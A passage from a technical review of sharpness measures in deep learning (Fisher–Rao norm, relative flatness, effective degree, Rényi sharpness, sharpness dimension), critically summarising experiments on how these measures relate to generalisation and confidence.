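Mason-Williams and colleagues use three measures of sharpness. One is relative flatness. Another is an average-case measure, the mean absolute change in loss over 100 random perturbations, divided by the radius. The third is the Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define by

‖w‖²_FR = E[ (w·∇ℓ)² ]

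Here ℓ is the loss on one example and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights w. The norm measures how strongly the loss on individual examples changes when all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor. If one draws the labels from the network's predicted probabilities, the square of the norm equals the average curvature wᵀHw in the direction of w.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the output f by the same constant. With M layers of weights, the derivative of f in the direction w is therefore M·f, and the chain rule gives

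‖w‖_FR = M · √E[ ⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩² ]

The right-hand side contains only outputs and labels, so two networks with the same architecture that compute the same function have the same norm. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this formula with M = 21 for ResNet-18, 18 for VGG-19 and 26 for their ViT. Their printed version omits the square and takes the derivative with respect to the weights, but their baseline results are about as large as the correct formula predicts. These architectures do not meet the formula's assumptions, which weakens its link to curvature. The choice of M does not affect comparisons within one architecture.

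The norm depends only on the outputs, so it does not by itself measure how tight a boundary is. For two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the term under the square root is the square of (1 − p)m, where p is the probability of the correct class and m is the margin between the logits. Both classifiers in the example have margins of 4, so both have a norm of 0.072. A margin of 2 gives 0.24 and a margin of 6 gives 0.015, so the norm depends heavily on confidence.

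In early experiments the norm rose and fell with the generalisation gap, as supporters of flatness would expect. Liang, Poggio and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and replaced a varying share of the labels with random ones. In one comparison the norm was 22.7 with the true labels and 36.0 with random ones.

### Toy functions and two circles

Mason-Williams and colleagues first trained a small network to reproduce seven mathematical functions that researchers use to test optimisers. Functions with steeply curved minima, such as Rosenbrock's, produced sharper networks than simple ones such as x² + y², even when training stopped at the same loss. The functions' different scales complicate this comparison. On the inputs used, Rosenbrock's function reaches about 24,800, while x² + y² reaches only 24.5. One of the matched losses was 300, which on x² +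 y² is worse than the average squared error of about 93 for a network that always outputs zero.

The two-circle experiment controls the scale better. The data are 100 points on two concentric circles, one for each class. For each version of the data, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a three-layer network from 100 random initialisations.

In one series of experiments, they gave each data point a random label with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The networks needed 20,000 passes through the data, instead of 300, to fit every label. These networks were much sharper than networks trained on correct labels, by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, and their test accuracy generally fell as the probability of a random label rose.

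In the other series the labels stayed correct and the inner circle grew from a single point to 90% of the outer circle's radius. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet both measures rose as the circles moved closer together. The increase in relative flatness was orders of magnitude smaller than with random labels.

Sharpness can therefore vary without memorisation, even among networks with no test error. It is less certain that the tight boundary itself caused the increase. The Fisher–Rao norm can rise only if the outputs change, so the networks trained on close circles were probably less confident after 300 passes. Relative flatness can respond to a tight boundary, low confidence or both.

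### Six training conditions from the same starting points

For the image experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained each network under six conditions. Three were an unregularised baseline, augmentation and weight decay, and the other three combined each of these with SAM. They repeated this with ten random seeds. For each seed, all six versions had the same initial weights and the same order of training data, and each trained for 100 passes through the data.

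The table shows the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies are the sums of test accuracy and generalisation gap.

| Condition | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average-case sharpness | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 72.0 | 0.000014 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 72.1 | 0.000034 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 0.000058 | 0.107 | 75 |
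| Weight decay + SAM | 100 | 80.2 | 0.000087 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 88.6 | 0.19 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 97.7 | 90.8 | 0.13 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Across the six averages, both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness have a τ of −1 with test error. Augmentation with SAM gave a sharper and more accurate network than the baseline for all ten seeds. It also raised accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C from 58.6% to 71.4%. However, weight decay alone doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without significantly changing accuracy.

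The next table compares the baseline with augmentation plus SAM in the other experiments. The GPT-2 model is a small, four-layer version trained to assign 15,000 generated names to 15 countries, with simulated typing errors as augmentation. The networks for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, started from pretrained weights. Every baseline reached about 100% training accuracy.

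| Network and data | Test accuracy (%), baseline / augmentation + SAM | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | Training accuracy with augmentation + SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.0 / 70.5 | 0.29 / 4.2 | 32 / 4,197 | 99.5 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 78.2 / 90.3 | 0.022 / 4.3 | 7 / 1,609 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 57.5 / 65.6 | 0.16 / 5.7 | 8 / 2,085 | 97.6 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 0.22 / 22 | 347 / 18,413 | 65.6 |
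| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.9 / 52.3 | 0.65 / 20 | 112 / 17,813 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 50.3 / 52.0 | 0.48 / 25 | – | 68.8 |
| VGG-19, TinyImageNet | 60.4 / 59.4 | 0.34 / 19 | – | 77.3 |
| GPT-2, names | 87.6 / 87.1 | 0.044 / 1.8 | 14 / 1,080 | 92.3 |

Sharpness increased in every row, but accuracy did not increase in all of them. In the GPT-2 model, augmentation plus SAM cut the generalisation gap from 12.4 points to 5.2 because training accuracy fell, and test accuracy also fell slightly. Augmentation alone raised the model's test accuracy to 88.8%.

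The clearest exceptions are on TinyImageNet. SAM alone raised the ResNet's accuracy to 53.7% and lowered its Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Augmentation alone multiplied the norm by more than 50 but raised accuracy by half a point. In VGG-19, augmentation raised the norm from 0.34 to 20 and lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the flatter VGG-19 networks performed better, and suggest that the augmented networks had not finished fitting their data.

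### Learning rate and batch size

The sign also depends on which setting varies. Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18 at two learning rates and two batch sizes. Among the four baselines, test accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.7%, 83.8% and 85.0%, while relative flatness (lower values mean flatter) fell from 35 to 28, 17 and 9. Flatter networks had lower error when the learning rate and batch size varied, but higher error when regularisation varied. Pooling all these networks could produce Simpson's paradox.

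Mason-Williams and colleagues report that, across these settings, flatter networks have smaller generalisation gaps when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with augmentation and SAM. This difference may arise because they compared flatness with the gap rather than with test error. With augmentation and SAM, the average gap stayed between 6.7 and 6.9 points in all four settings, so there was almost no variation to correlate with flatness. Test error varied more, ranging from 6.7% to 9.2%, and the setting with the lowest test error also had the lowest Fisher–Rao norm, 1.01 compared with 5.57 in the setting with the highest test error.

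### Sharper solutions from SAM

Surprisingly, SAM often produced sharper solutions, although it is designed to find flat ones. The effect depended on its radius, ρ. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training with ρ = 0.0025 made the network flatter than the baseline by all three measures and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. At the usual radius of 0.05, the network was sharper by all three. Relative flatness reached 4,876 at a radius of 0.25 and then fell to 4,156 at 0.5, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 62.9%.

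Mason-Williams and colleagues explain that SAM lowers the loss at the worst nearby perturbation, which need not lower the Fisher–Rao norm or relative flatness. The result at the smallest radius fits the proof by Wen and colleagues that SAM reduces curvature when the radius ρ is small. At large radii, SAM also kept the networks from fully fitting their training data, with training accuracy of about 93% at ρ = 0.25 and 65% at ρ = 0.5.

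### How much confidence could explain

None of the three measures uses normalised logits, so a network that fits its training data less confidently can look sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained for the same number of passes in every condition rather than to the same training loss, and augmentation makes the training set harder to fit in that many passes.

The formula for the Fisher–Rao norm can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose there are ten classes, every training image has the same loss, and the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The baseline ResNet-18 had an average training loss of about 0.0001. From the loss alone, the formula would give a norm of 0.024, close to the reported value of about 0.03. A loss of 0.0005 would be enough to produce the norm of 0.107 found with SAM, and a loss of 0.05 would produce the 5.57 found with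 augmentation and SAM together.

A loss of that size is plausible for the last network, which misclassified 2.3% of its training images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so these images alone would bring the average to at least 0.016, 160 times the baseline's. The 1% limit on training error that Andriushchenko and colleagues used would have excluded this network. Relative flatness is also sensitive to confidence. If the weights and features stayed the same, raising the loss from 0.0001 to 0.05 would increase relative flatness roughly 500-fold. The observed increase was 144-fold.

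The objection about training error applies less to the augmented CIFAR-100 ResNets, because they classified more than 99% of their training images correctly. But their confidence could still have differed from the baseline's.

Mason-Williams and colleagues had used augmented images to measure the networks trained with augmentation. Because this could have affected the comparison, they repeated the measurements on the original images. The average-case sharpness of the ResNet-18 trained with augmentation fell from 0.19 to 0.016, which was still more than 1,000 times the baseline's. Its Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness hardly changed. The networks trained with augmentation were therefore sharper than the baselines even on the same images, but this check does not control for differences in the networks' confidence.

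### Random labels on CIFAR-10

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tried to link sharpness to complexity directly. They trained ResNet-18 with 0% to 100% random labels until it fitted every label, then measured sharpness using the original, correct labels.

| Random labels | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.031 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 108 | 38.6 |
| 60% | 204 | 45.0 |
| 100% | 283 | 47.1 |

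The huge rise in the Fisher–Rao norm comes mainly from the choice of labels. A network that has memorised random labels is confidently wrong about most of those images once the correct labels are restored, and each error adds roughly the square of its margin to the average. Relative flatness for the output layer depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels. It rose by 40% while the training loss rose by only about 9%, so this increase, though smaller than the rise in the Fisher–Rao norm, is better evidence that a more complex function can be sharper.

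The same numbers are hard to reconcile with the wider interpretation. Measured on the original images, the network trained with augmentation had a relative flatness of 2,973, about 63 times that of the network that had memorised 50,000 random labels. If relative flatness measured the complexity of the learned function, the augmented network's function would be far more complex than one that memorises random labels. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how closely the two networks fitted their training labels.

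Mason-Williams and colleagues do not measure complexity separately from sharpness in the image networks. They present function complexity as a way to interpret the results, leave a formal definition to future work, and say the causal relationship between training, function and sharpness is unresolved.

### Effective degree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, offer a measure of complexity that does not use the weights. They take two examples x₁ and x₂ and give the network a series of blends

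x(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α from 0 to 1

They then approximate the output along this path by a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which T₀ is constant, T₁ is a straight line and higher members oscillate more. If cₖ is the coefficient of Tₖ, the effective degree is

ED = Σₖ k·|cₖ|

A normalised version divides this by Σₖ |cₖ|. The final value is an average over many pairs of examples.

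For instance, coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on T₀, T₁ and T₂ give an effective degree of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, while coefficients of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on T₀, T₁ and T₅ give 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1. An output that jumps suddenly at a boundary needs many high-degree terms, so tight or irregular boundaries should increase the measure.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5. The effective degrees were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92, increasing with the true degree. Doubling the outputs raised them to 1.34, 2.33 and 5.30 but left the normalised version of the measure almost unchanged.

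They then trained ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, each with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and three seeds per combination. In both architectures, effective degree had a positive Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap, stronger than that of ordinary or adaptive sharpness. In a more demanding test, on the CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree was again positively correlated with the gap, while both kinds of sharpness were negatively correlated with it. This was true whether or not the models were trained with mixup.

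These results fit the idea that properties of the learned function matter more than curvature, but not the idea that sharpness measures the function's complexity. Among the CLIP models, those with smaller gaps tended to be sharper and to have simpler functions. If sharpness measured complexity, the sharper models should have had more complex functions.

Confidence could also contribute to the opposite signs here. As with geodesic sharpness, CLIP models with larger gaps may look flatter because their logits are larger. Larger logits also make the predicted probabilities change more abruptly between images, which raises the unnormalised effective degree. The normalised version is less sensitive to this, but Zhang and colleagues tried both and reported whichever correlated best. For ImageNet, they also chose among three ways of compressing the outputs. They gave the sharpness measures a similar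 advantage by choosing the best radius.

Training experiments provide evidence that does not rely on correlations. Zhang and colleagues raised the test accuracy of ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8% by adding effective degree to the training loss, while SAM reached 87.9%. The gain disappeared when they replaced the images at the ends of each path with random pixels, so the function's behaviour near real data seems to matter. In CLIP models of two sizes, the same penalty raised average accuracy on five shifted test sets by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

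But a simpler function does not always generalise better. Zhang and colleagues joined CIFAR-10 photographs to handwritten digits that also revealed the correct class. A network trained with the penalty was 99.9% accurate on these pairs, but its accuracy fell to 48% when they randomised the digits. Randomising the photographs made no difference. An ordinary network behaved in almost the same way, so the penalty had not stopped the network from relying on the digits, which were the easier feature.

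## The view that curvature at one point is too little information

Effective degree leaves the weights out of the measurement. Two other papers from 2026 keep the Hessian but argue that generalisation depends on its full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum. At a small radius, average-case sharpness depends only on the sum of these eigenvalues, and worst-case sharpness only on the largest. If the papers are right, the sign of τ may change because the usual measures discard the part of the spectrum that matters for generalisation.

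*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026) measures how unevenly curvature is distributed across directions in parameter space. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) go further in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, arguing that a single solution is the wrong thing to study because training with a large learning rate may never settle on one.

### Rényi sharpness

Take the Hessian for the weights of one layer and divide each eigenvalue by their sum. The results p₁, …, pₙ add up to 1, like probabilities, so one can compute their Rényi entropy, a standard quantity from information theory:

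R_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α, with α > 0 and α ≠ 1

Rényi sharpness is the negative Rényi entropy, −R_α, of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It ranges from −log n, when all n eigenvalues are equal, to zero, when one direction has all the curvature.

In the earlier comparison of two minima, A had curvatures 100 and 1, and B had 60 and 60. With α = 0.5, Rényi sharpness is −0.18 for A and −0.69 for B. A is therefore sharper by this measure, as it is by worst-case sharpness, but B is sharper by the trace. A third minimum with curvatures 1 and 0.01 also has a Rényi sharpness of −0.18, even though the loss around it rises 100 times more slowly than around A. Unlike the other measures, Rényi sharpness depends only on the relative sizes of the curvatures, not on how much the loss rises.

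The order α determines how much the smaller eigenvalues count. For curvatures 97, 1, 1 and 1, Rényi sharpness is −0.50 at α = 0.5 and −0.09 at α = 1.5, which is close to 0, the value when all the curvature is in one direction. Zhang, Sun and Liu found that most eigenvalues in each layer are close to zero and a few are large. They recommend α = 0.5 for layers that also have a group of mid-sized eigenvalues, and α = 1.5 for the others.

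### Why an uneven spectrum might matter

Like Petzka and colleagues, they start from the fact that a change in a layer's input has the same effect as a change in its weights. If no direction has unusually high curvature, a small difference between training and test data should raise the loss only a little. They argue that the trace and the largest eigenvalue each reflect only part of the spectrum, while Rényi entropy reflects all of it.

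Rényi sharpness is lower when curvature is spread more evenly across directions. This works as a measure of sharpness only for networks with the same total curvature, where an even spectrum has the smallest possible maximum. A minimum with curvatures 60 and 60 has lower Rényi sharpness than one with curvatures 1 and 0.01, even though its curvature is higher in every direction.

Zhang, Sun and Liu discard the total because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the total without changing the function the network computes. The rescaling multiplies all the eigenvalues of a layer's Hessian by the same factor, so the values pᵢ stay the same. They prove that Rényi sharpness is invariant to this rescaling for each layer separately, though not for the whole network.

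Rényi sharpness loses its invariance when single neurons are rescaled. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, each activated by a different one of two training examples, with strength 1. With squared loss, the Hessian for the two output weights has equal eigenvalues, and Rényi sharpness is −0.69. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues now have a ratio of 100 to 1 and Rényi sharpness rises to −0.18. Adaptive sharpness would stay the same. So the argument for ignoring the total curvature also applies, to some extent, to the shape of the spectrum.

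They also derive two PAC-Bayes bounds. In one of them, the penalty for a layer with n weights and N training examples is

√( (−½R_α + log(2√N/q) + C) / (2(N − 1)) )

where q is the permitted probability of failure. The entropy R_α lies between 0 and log n, which is only 13.8 for a million weights. With 50,000 training images, going from the most uneven spectrum to a perfectly even one can therefore lower the bound by at most 0.008. The gaps between test and training loss in their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

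The proof starts from a penalty that contains ½ log det H, half the logarithm of the product of the eigenvalues. This splits into a part that depends on the shape of the spectrum and a part equal to ½n log tr(H), which the authors absorb into the constant C. For a million weights, doubling the trace changes the second part by about 350,000, whereas the entropy term can change by at most 6.9. The authors also measured log det H for whole networks, and its τ with the loss gap was negative in all six of their main settings, from −0.20 to −0.61. The bound is therefore a poor explanation for the correlations they found with Rényi sharpness.

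### One sign in nine collections

The correlations themselves are much stronger evidence. Zhang, Sun and Liu trained ResNets and vision transformers using either Adam or SGD with momentum. For each optimiser, they combined three pairs of learning rate and batch size with five strengths of weight decay, or six for TinyImageNet. They measured sharpness on 1,000 or 2,000 training images without augmentation, and generalisation by the loss gap, which is test loss minus training loss.

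| Networks and data | Models | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Trace | Adaptive worst-case, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.11 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
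| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 36 | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 | 0.26 |

They then tested Rényi sharpness on harder cases. For CIFAR-10, they trained four times as many ResNet-18s by including versions with and without mixup and stronger augmentation. These differences had hidden the positive correlation among the ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but Rényi sharpness still had a τ of 0.63 for the second-to-last layer and 0.70 for the last. For the 56 ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, τ was 0.82 for the whole network, compared with −0.55 for adaptive sharpness with the ℓ∞ norm. For the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, it was 0.67 for the last layer, although geodesic sharpness has a τ of about −0.7 with the accuracy gap for the same models.

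No other curvature measure discussed so far has kept the same sign across so many collections. The paper reports the α with the highest τ for each layer, which somewhat inflates the results. In several layers of the CIFAR-10 ViTs, τ fell to around zero at other values of α. But in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, the best α was on the side of 1 predicted from the shape of the spectrum, and the paper also used the best radius for the competing sharpness measures. Selection alone is very unlikely to produce a τ of 0.82 among 56 models, where the standard error is about 0.09.

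The τ values from the collections of 30 networks are less reliable than one would expect from that sample size. If weight decay made little difference, each collection would amount to six distinct networks, and the standard error of τ would be 0.35 instead of 0.13. The paper also pools networks trained with SGD and Adam, so a difference between the two optimisers could account for part of each τ.

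### Confidence again

A more serious difficulty is that confidence could raise both Rényi sharpness and the loss gap. For example, a classifier might have two weights and two training examples, with each example's margin equal to a different weight. At margins of 2 and 3, the curvatures are 0.105 and 0.045, and Rényi sharpness with α = 0.5 is −0.65. Doubling both weights changes no prediction, but the curvatures fall to 0.018 and 0.0025. The trace drops by a factor of seven, while Rényi sharpness rises to −0.50 because the curvature of the better-fitted example shrinks faster.

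Greater confidence also raises the loss gap. Suppose every training example and 90% of test examples have a margin of 4, and the other 10% of test examples have a margin of −4. The loss gap is then exactly 0.4. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.8 but leaves the test error at 10%.

If the networks in a collection differ mainly in confidence, Rényi sharpness could therefore have a positive τ with the loss gap and the trace a negative one. Five of the six rows of the table show this pattern, although the trace's τ in the first row is close to zero. If confidence does explain the pattern, neither correlation is evidence about accuracy. Zhang, Sun and Liu did not control for confidence by normalising the logits or by using test error as the outcome. Both would be simple to do with the models they already have.

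Using an approximation of Rényi sharpness as a training penalty raised accuracy. A ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 reached 75.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, 74.9% for SAM and 75.2% for adaptive SAM. But the approximation replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, and the resulting method perturbs the weights along the gradient, as SAM does. Only the length of the perturbation differs, so the gain may have little to do with the shape of the Hessian's spectrum.

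### Training that never settles

Rényi sharpness still describes a single set of weights. Tuci and colleagues object to relying on a single set of weights when the learning rate η is large enough for the largest eigenvalue to reach the stability threshold 2/η.

For example, the one-weight loss log cosh(w) has gradient tanh(w) and a minimum at zero, where its curvature is 1. With a learning rate of η = 3, the stability threshold 2/η is about 0.67, so gradient descent cannot settle at the minimum. The curvature is lower far from zero, so the weight doesn't diverge either. It ends up jumping between about 1.29 and −1.29 forever.

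With many weights and random batches, training can be chaotic, meaning that two runs with almost the same weights and the same batches drift apart. Tuci and colleagues define where such training ends up by fixing a sequence of batches that stretches back into the past and imagining runs that start from many different weights at earlier and earlier times. The attractor is the set that all these runs approach by the present. It can be a fractal, with a dimension that is not a whole number.

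Whether two training runs drift apart depends on how each step changes a small difference between their weights. A step of full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the difference along a direction of curvature a by |1 − ηa|. With η = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 for a curvature of 25 and 0.5 for a curvature of 5. Zero curvature leaves the difference unchanged, and any negative curvature makes it grow.

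Tuci and colleagues define λₖ from the logarithm of the k-th largest of these factors. They take its highest value anywhere on the attractor and average over the random batches:

λₖ = E[ max log σₖ(w) over all w on the attractor ]

Here σₖ(w) is the k-th largest stretching factor of one step at w. The λₖ are rates of stretching, not eigenvalues of the Hessian. The sum λ₁ + … + λⱼ limits how fast a j-dimensional volume can grow.

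### The sharpness dimension

Let j be the largest number for which λ₁ + … + λⱼ is at least zero. The sharpness dimension is

D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

If λ₁ is negative, all differences shrink and D = 0. If the sum over all directions is non-negative, D is the number of weights.

For rates of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the running sums are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, so j = 3 and D = 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. For rates of 0.5 and −0.6, the sums are 0.5 and −0.1, so j = 1 and D = 1 + 0.5/0.6 ≈ 1.83. The second system has the larger leading rate but the smaller dimension, because its next direction shrinks fast enough to cancel the stretching. Adding directions that shrink faster would not change its dimension.

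The two papers agree that the shape of the spectrum matters, but disagree about which shape is good. When η = 0.1, four curvatures of 25 all stretch differences, so D is 4, its maximum. Curvatures of 25, 5, 5 and 5 give a D of 1.58. The order is reversed for Rényi sharpness, which at α = 0.5 is lower for the four equal curvatures (−1.39) than for the unequal ones (−1.23).

The same example shows that D depends directly on the learning rate. If η falls to 0.05 while the curvatures stay at 25, 5, 5 and 5, distances shrink along every direction and D drops from 1.58 to 0. Across networks trained with different learning rates, D could therefore predict the generalisation gap partly because its formula includes the learning rate. This would fit the view that sharpness stands in for training settings.

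### What the theorem bounds

The theorem limits the largest generalisation gap anywhere on the attractor, not the gap of the particular network that training returns. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − q − γ, this gap is at most

2Kε + 2B√( 4D·log(1/ε) / n ) + ( I + log(1/q) + CB² ) / √n

for every sufficiently small ε, where the limit on ε depends on n and γ. The loss must lie between 0 and B and change by at most K per unit of distance in the weights. C is a constant, and I measures how strongly the attractor depends on the training data. I could be large, although Tuci and colleagues also prove a version that replaces it with an assumption about how little the attractor moves when some training examples change.

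The proof also requires that:

- the attractor exists, is unique and is bounded;
- the training step is a twice-differentiable function of the weights and never flattens any direction completely;
- volumes grow at nearly the same exponential rate from every point on the attractor.

Standard classifiers don't satisfy all of the theory's assumptions, because ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and ReLU networks are not twice differentiable. The theory also assumes that every training step applies the same update rule to a fresh random batch, which excludes a decaying learning rate.

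Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is informative only if D is small. With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the second term alone exceeds B, the largest possible loss, unless D is below about 800. The smallest network in the MNIST experiments has 12,960 weights.

### From MNIST to GPT-2

Tuci and colleagues trained that three-layer network with five learning rates and five batch sizes. It was small enough for them to compute the full spectrum. D had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap of all the measures they tried, while λ₁ alone had a weak negative correlation. For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, they had to estimate the spectrum. D again had the highest overall τ, but a measure based on the path of the weights during training did slightly better when they varied one hyperparameter at a time.

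They also followed small networks during grokking on addition modulo 97. In one run, D rose while test accuracy improved slowly, fell sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again after accuracy reached 100%. The last rise doesn't fit a simple link between D and the gap, since the accuracy gap had closed by then.

The largest experiment trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The grids for SGD and for SGD with momentum each had 25 combinations, again from five learning rates and five batch sizes. The grid for AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, had 36 combinations, from four learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay.

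Under AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the loss gap, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Tuci and colleagues call ordinary sharpness an unreliable indicator for the experiment as a whole, but they don't state the sign of its correlation under the other two optimisers, so their description doesn't establish that the sign changes with the optimiser. The estimates of D had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across all three optimisers, especially when the researchers smoothed the spectrum first.

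The AdamW result is the most striking and the hardest to connect to the theory. Tuci and colleagues calculated the stretching rates as log|1 − ηa| for all three optimisers. This is the right formula for gradient descent, but AdamW, like Adam, rescales each weight's step, so it stretches differences at other rates. The authors leave extending the theory to such optimisers for future work. D may still be a useful predictor under AdamW, but it isn't the dimension bound of the set that AdamW explores.

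The loss gap can also be a misleading measure of generalisation here, because a wide grid of learning rates is likely to include some models that have barely begun to fit their training text. These models have a small gap despite a poor test loss.

### The cost of a whole spectrum

The Hessian of the three-layer MNIST network has 168 million entries and fits easily in a computer's memory. GPT-2's would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Both papers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature to avoid storing the Hessian. This method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, which requires only computations similar to those for a gradient. It then builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

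These measures still take a lot of computation. For Rényi sharpness, Zhang, Sun and Liu used 100 random vectors with 15 multiplications each, or 1,500 per layer. Estimating D for the three-layer network took 500 runs of 100 steps, or 50,000 multiplications. Andriushchenko and colleagues use 20 gradient steps per batch to search for worst-case sharpness.

D is also sensitive to the eigenvalues near zero, which are the hardest to estimate. If one direction stretches at a rate of 0.5 and a million others shrink at 0.000001 each, it takes 500,000 of the shrinking directions to cancel the stretching, so D is about 500,000. If they shrank at half that rate, D would be about a million. Most eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, so small errors in them could change how models rank by D.

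The theory takes the highest stretching rates over the entire attractor, but computing the spectrum takes so much computation that the experiments do it at only one set of weights near the end of training. In practice, D therefore uses more information about the curvature at one point and none from other points.

Both measures have been tested on a narrow range of tasks. The correlations for Rényi sharpness all come from image classifiers, and those for D come from MNIST, modular addition and one language dataset. Neither paper reports correlations with OOD error, for which the reversals among the CLIP and BERT models were largest. The team that proposed each measure also ran the tests and chose the estimator's settings. An independent group could make the evidence much stronger by fixing α, or the smoothing method, before looking at the gaps.

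## Experiments that separate the explanations

The explanations for the reversals differ on whether lower sharpness reduces error at all. If researchers have measured sharpness in the wrong coordinates, or from too little of the Hessian's spectrum, flatness may well help, and a better measure should have a positive τ everywhere. If sharpness is only a proxy for training settings, no measure can have a positive τ everywhere. On intermediate views, flatness helps only for some data or some functions.

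### What each explanation predicts

Four tests could tell the explanations apart.

| Source of the reversals | Only the seed varies | Symmetries and logit scale removed | Only the data change | Sharpness changed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates | τ positive with a corrected measure | τ positive in every collection | τ stays positive | Lower sharpness, lower error |
| Training settings | τ near zero | Sign still differs between collections | Sign changes if the best settings change | No effect on error |
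| Data | Sign depends on data and measure | Sign still differs between datasets | Sign can reverse | Error falls if the measure suits the data |
| Learned function | Sign depends on what each run learns | Sign still differs | Harder tasks give sharper networks, even without errors | Error falls if the sharpness came from memorisation |
| Partial spectrum | τ positive with the full spectrum | Sign still differs for trace and λmax | τ stays positive with the full spectrum | Lowering λmax alone need not help |

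The first three tests have partial answers. Training settings cannot explain the strongly negative τ on HANS-L among BERT models that differ only in their seed. Geodesic sharpness removes the effect of attention's symmetries, but not of the logits' scale, and the sign of its correlation with generalisation still differs between CLIP and BERT. In the two-circle experiment of Mason-Williams and colleagues, moving the classes closer together made networks sharper, although they still classified every point correctly.

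The seed test also avoids a problem with Jiang and colleagues' earlier check for confounders, which controlled for at most two hyperparameters at a time. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this method is guaranteed to detect a causal link only if it controls for every hyperparameter, but that the measured association would then be zero. Runs with the same settings but different seeds still differ in sharpness and error, so the seed test can measure a correlation while holding every hyperparameter fixed.

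### Varying one hyperparameter at a time

Runs that share all their settings often differ little in error, so most large studies vary the settings and try to limit confounding in the analysis. The granulated τ of Jiang and colleagues does this by comparing only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. Suppose a collection has four networks:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Sharpness | Generalisation gap (points) |
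|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Off | 3 | 8 |
| Large | Off | 1 | 6 |
| Small | On | 7 | 5 |
| Large | On | 5 | 3 |

Of the six pairs, two are concordant and four discordant, so the ordinary τ is −0.33. The granulated version drops the two pairs that differ in both settings. In the two pairs that differ only in learning rate, the sharper network has the larger gap, so τ is 1. In the two that differ only in weight decay, the sharper network has the smaller gap, so τ is −1. These two values cancel when averaged, so the granulated τ is 0.

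In the version that Nakai and colleagues use, S is the set of all groups in which one hyperparameter varies, τₛ is the correlation within group s, and

Ψ = (1/|S|) Σₛ τₛ

Jiang and colleagues average within each hyperparameter, then weight the hyperparameters equally. In the version above, a hyperparameter with two values gets more weight than one with five values, because it splits the collection into more groups.

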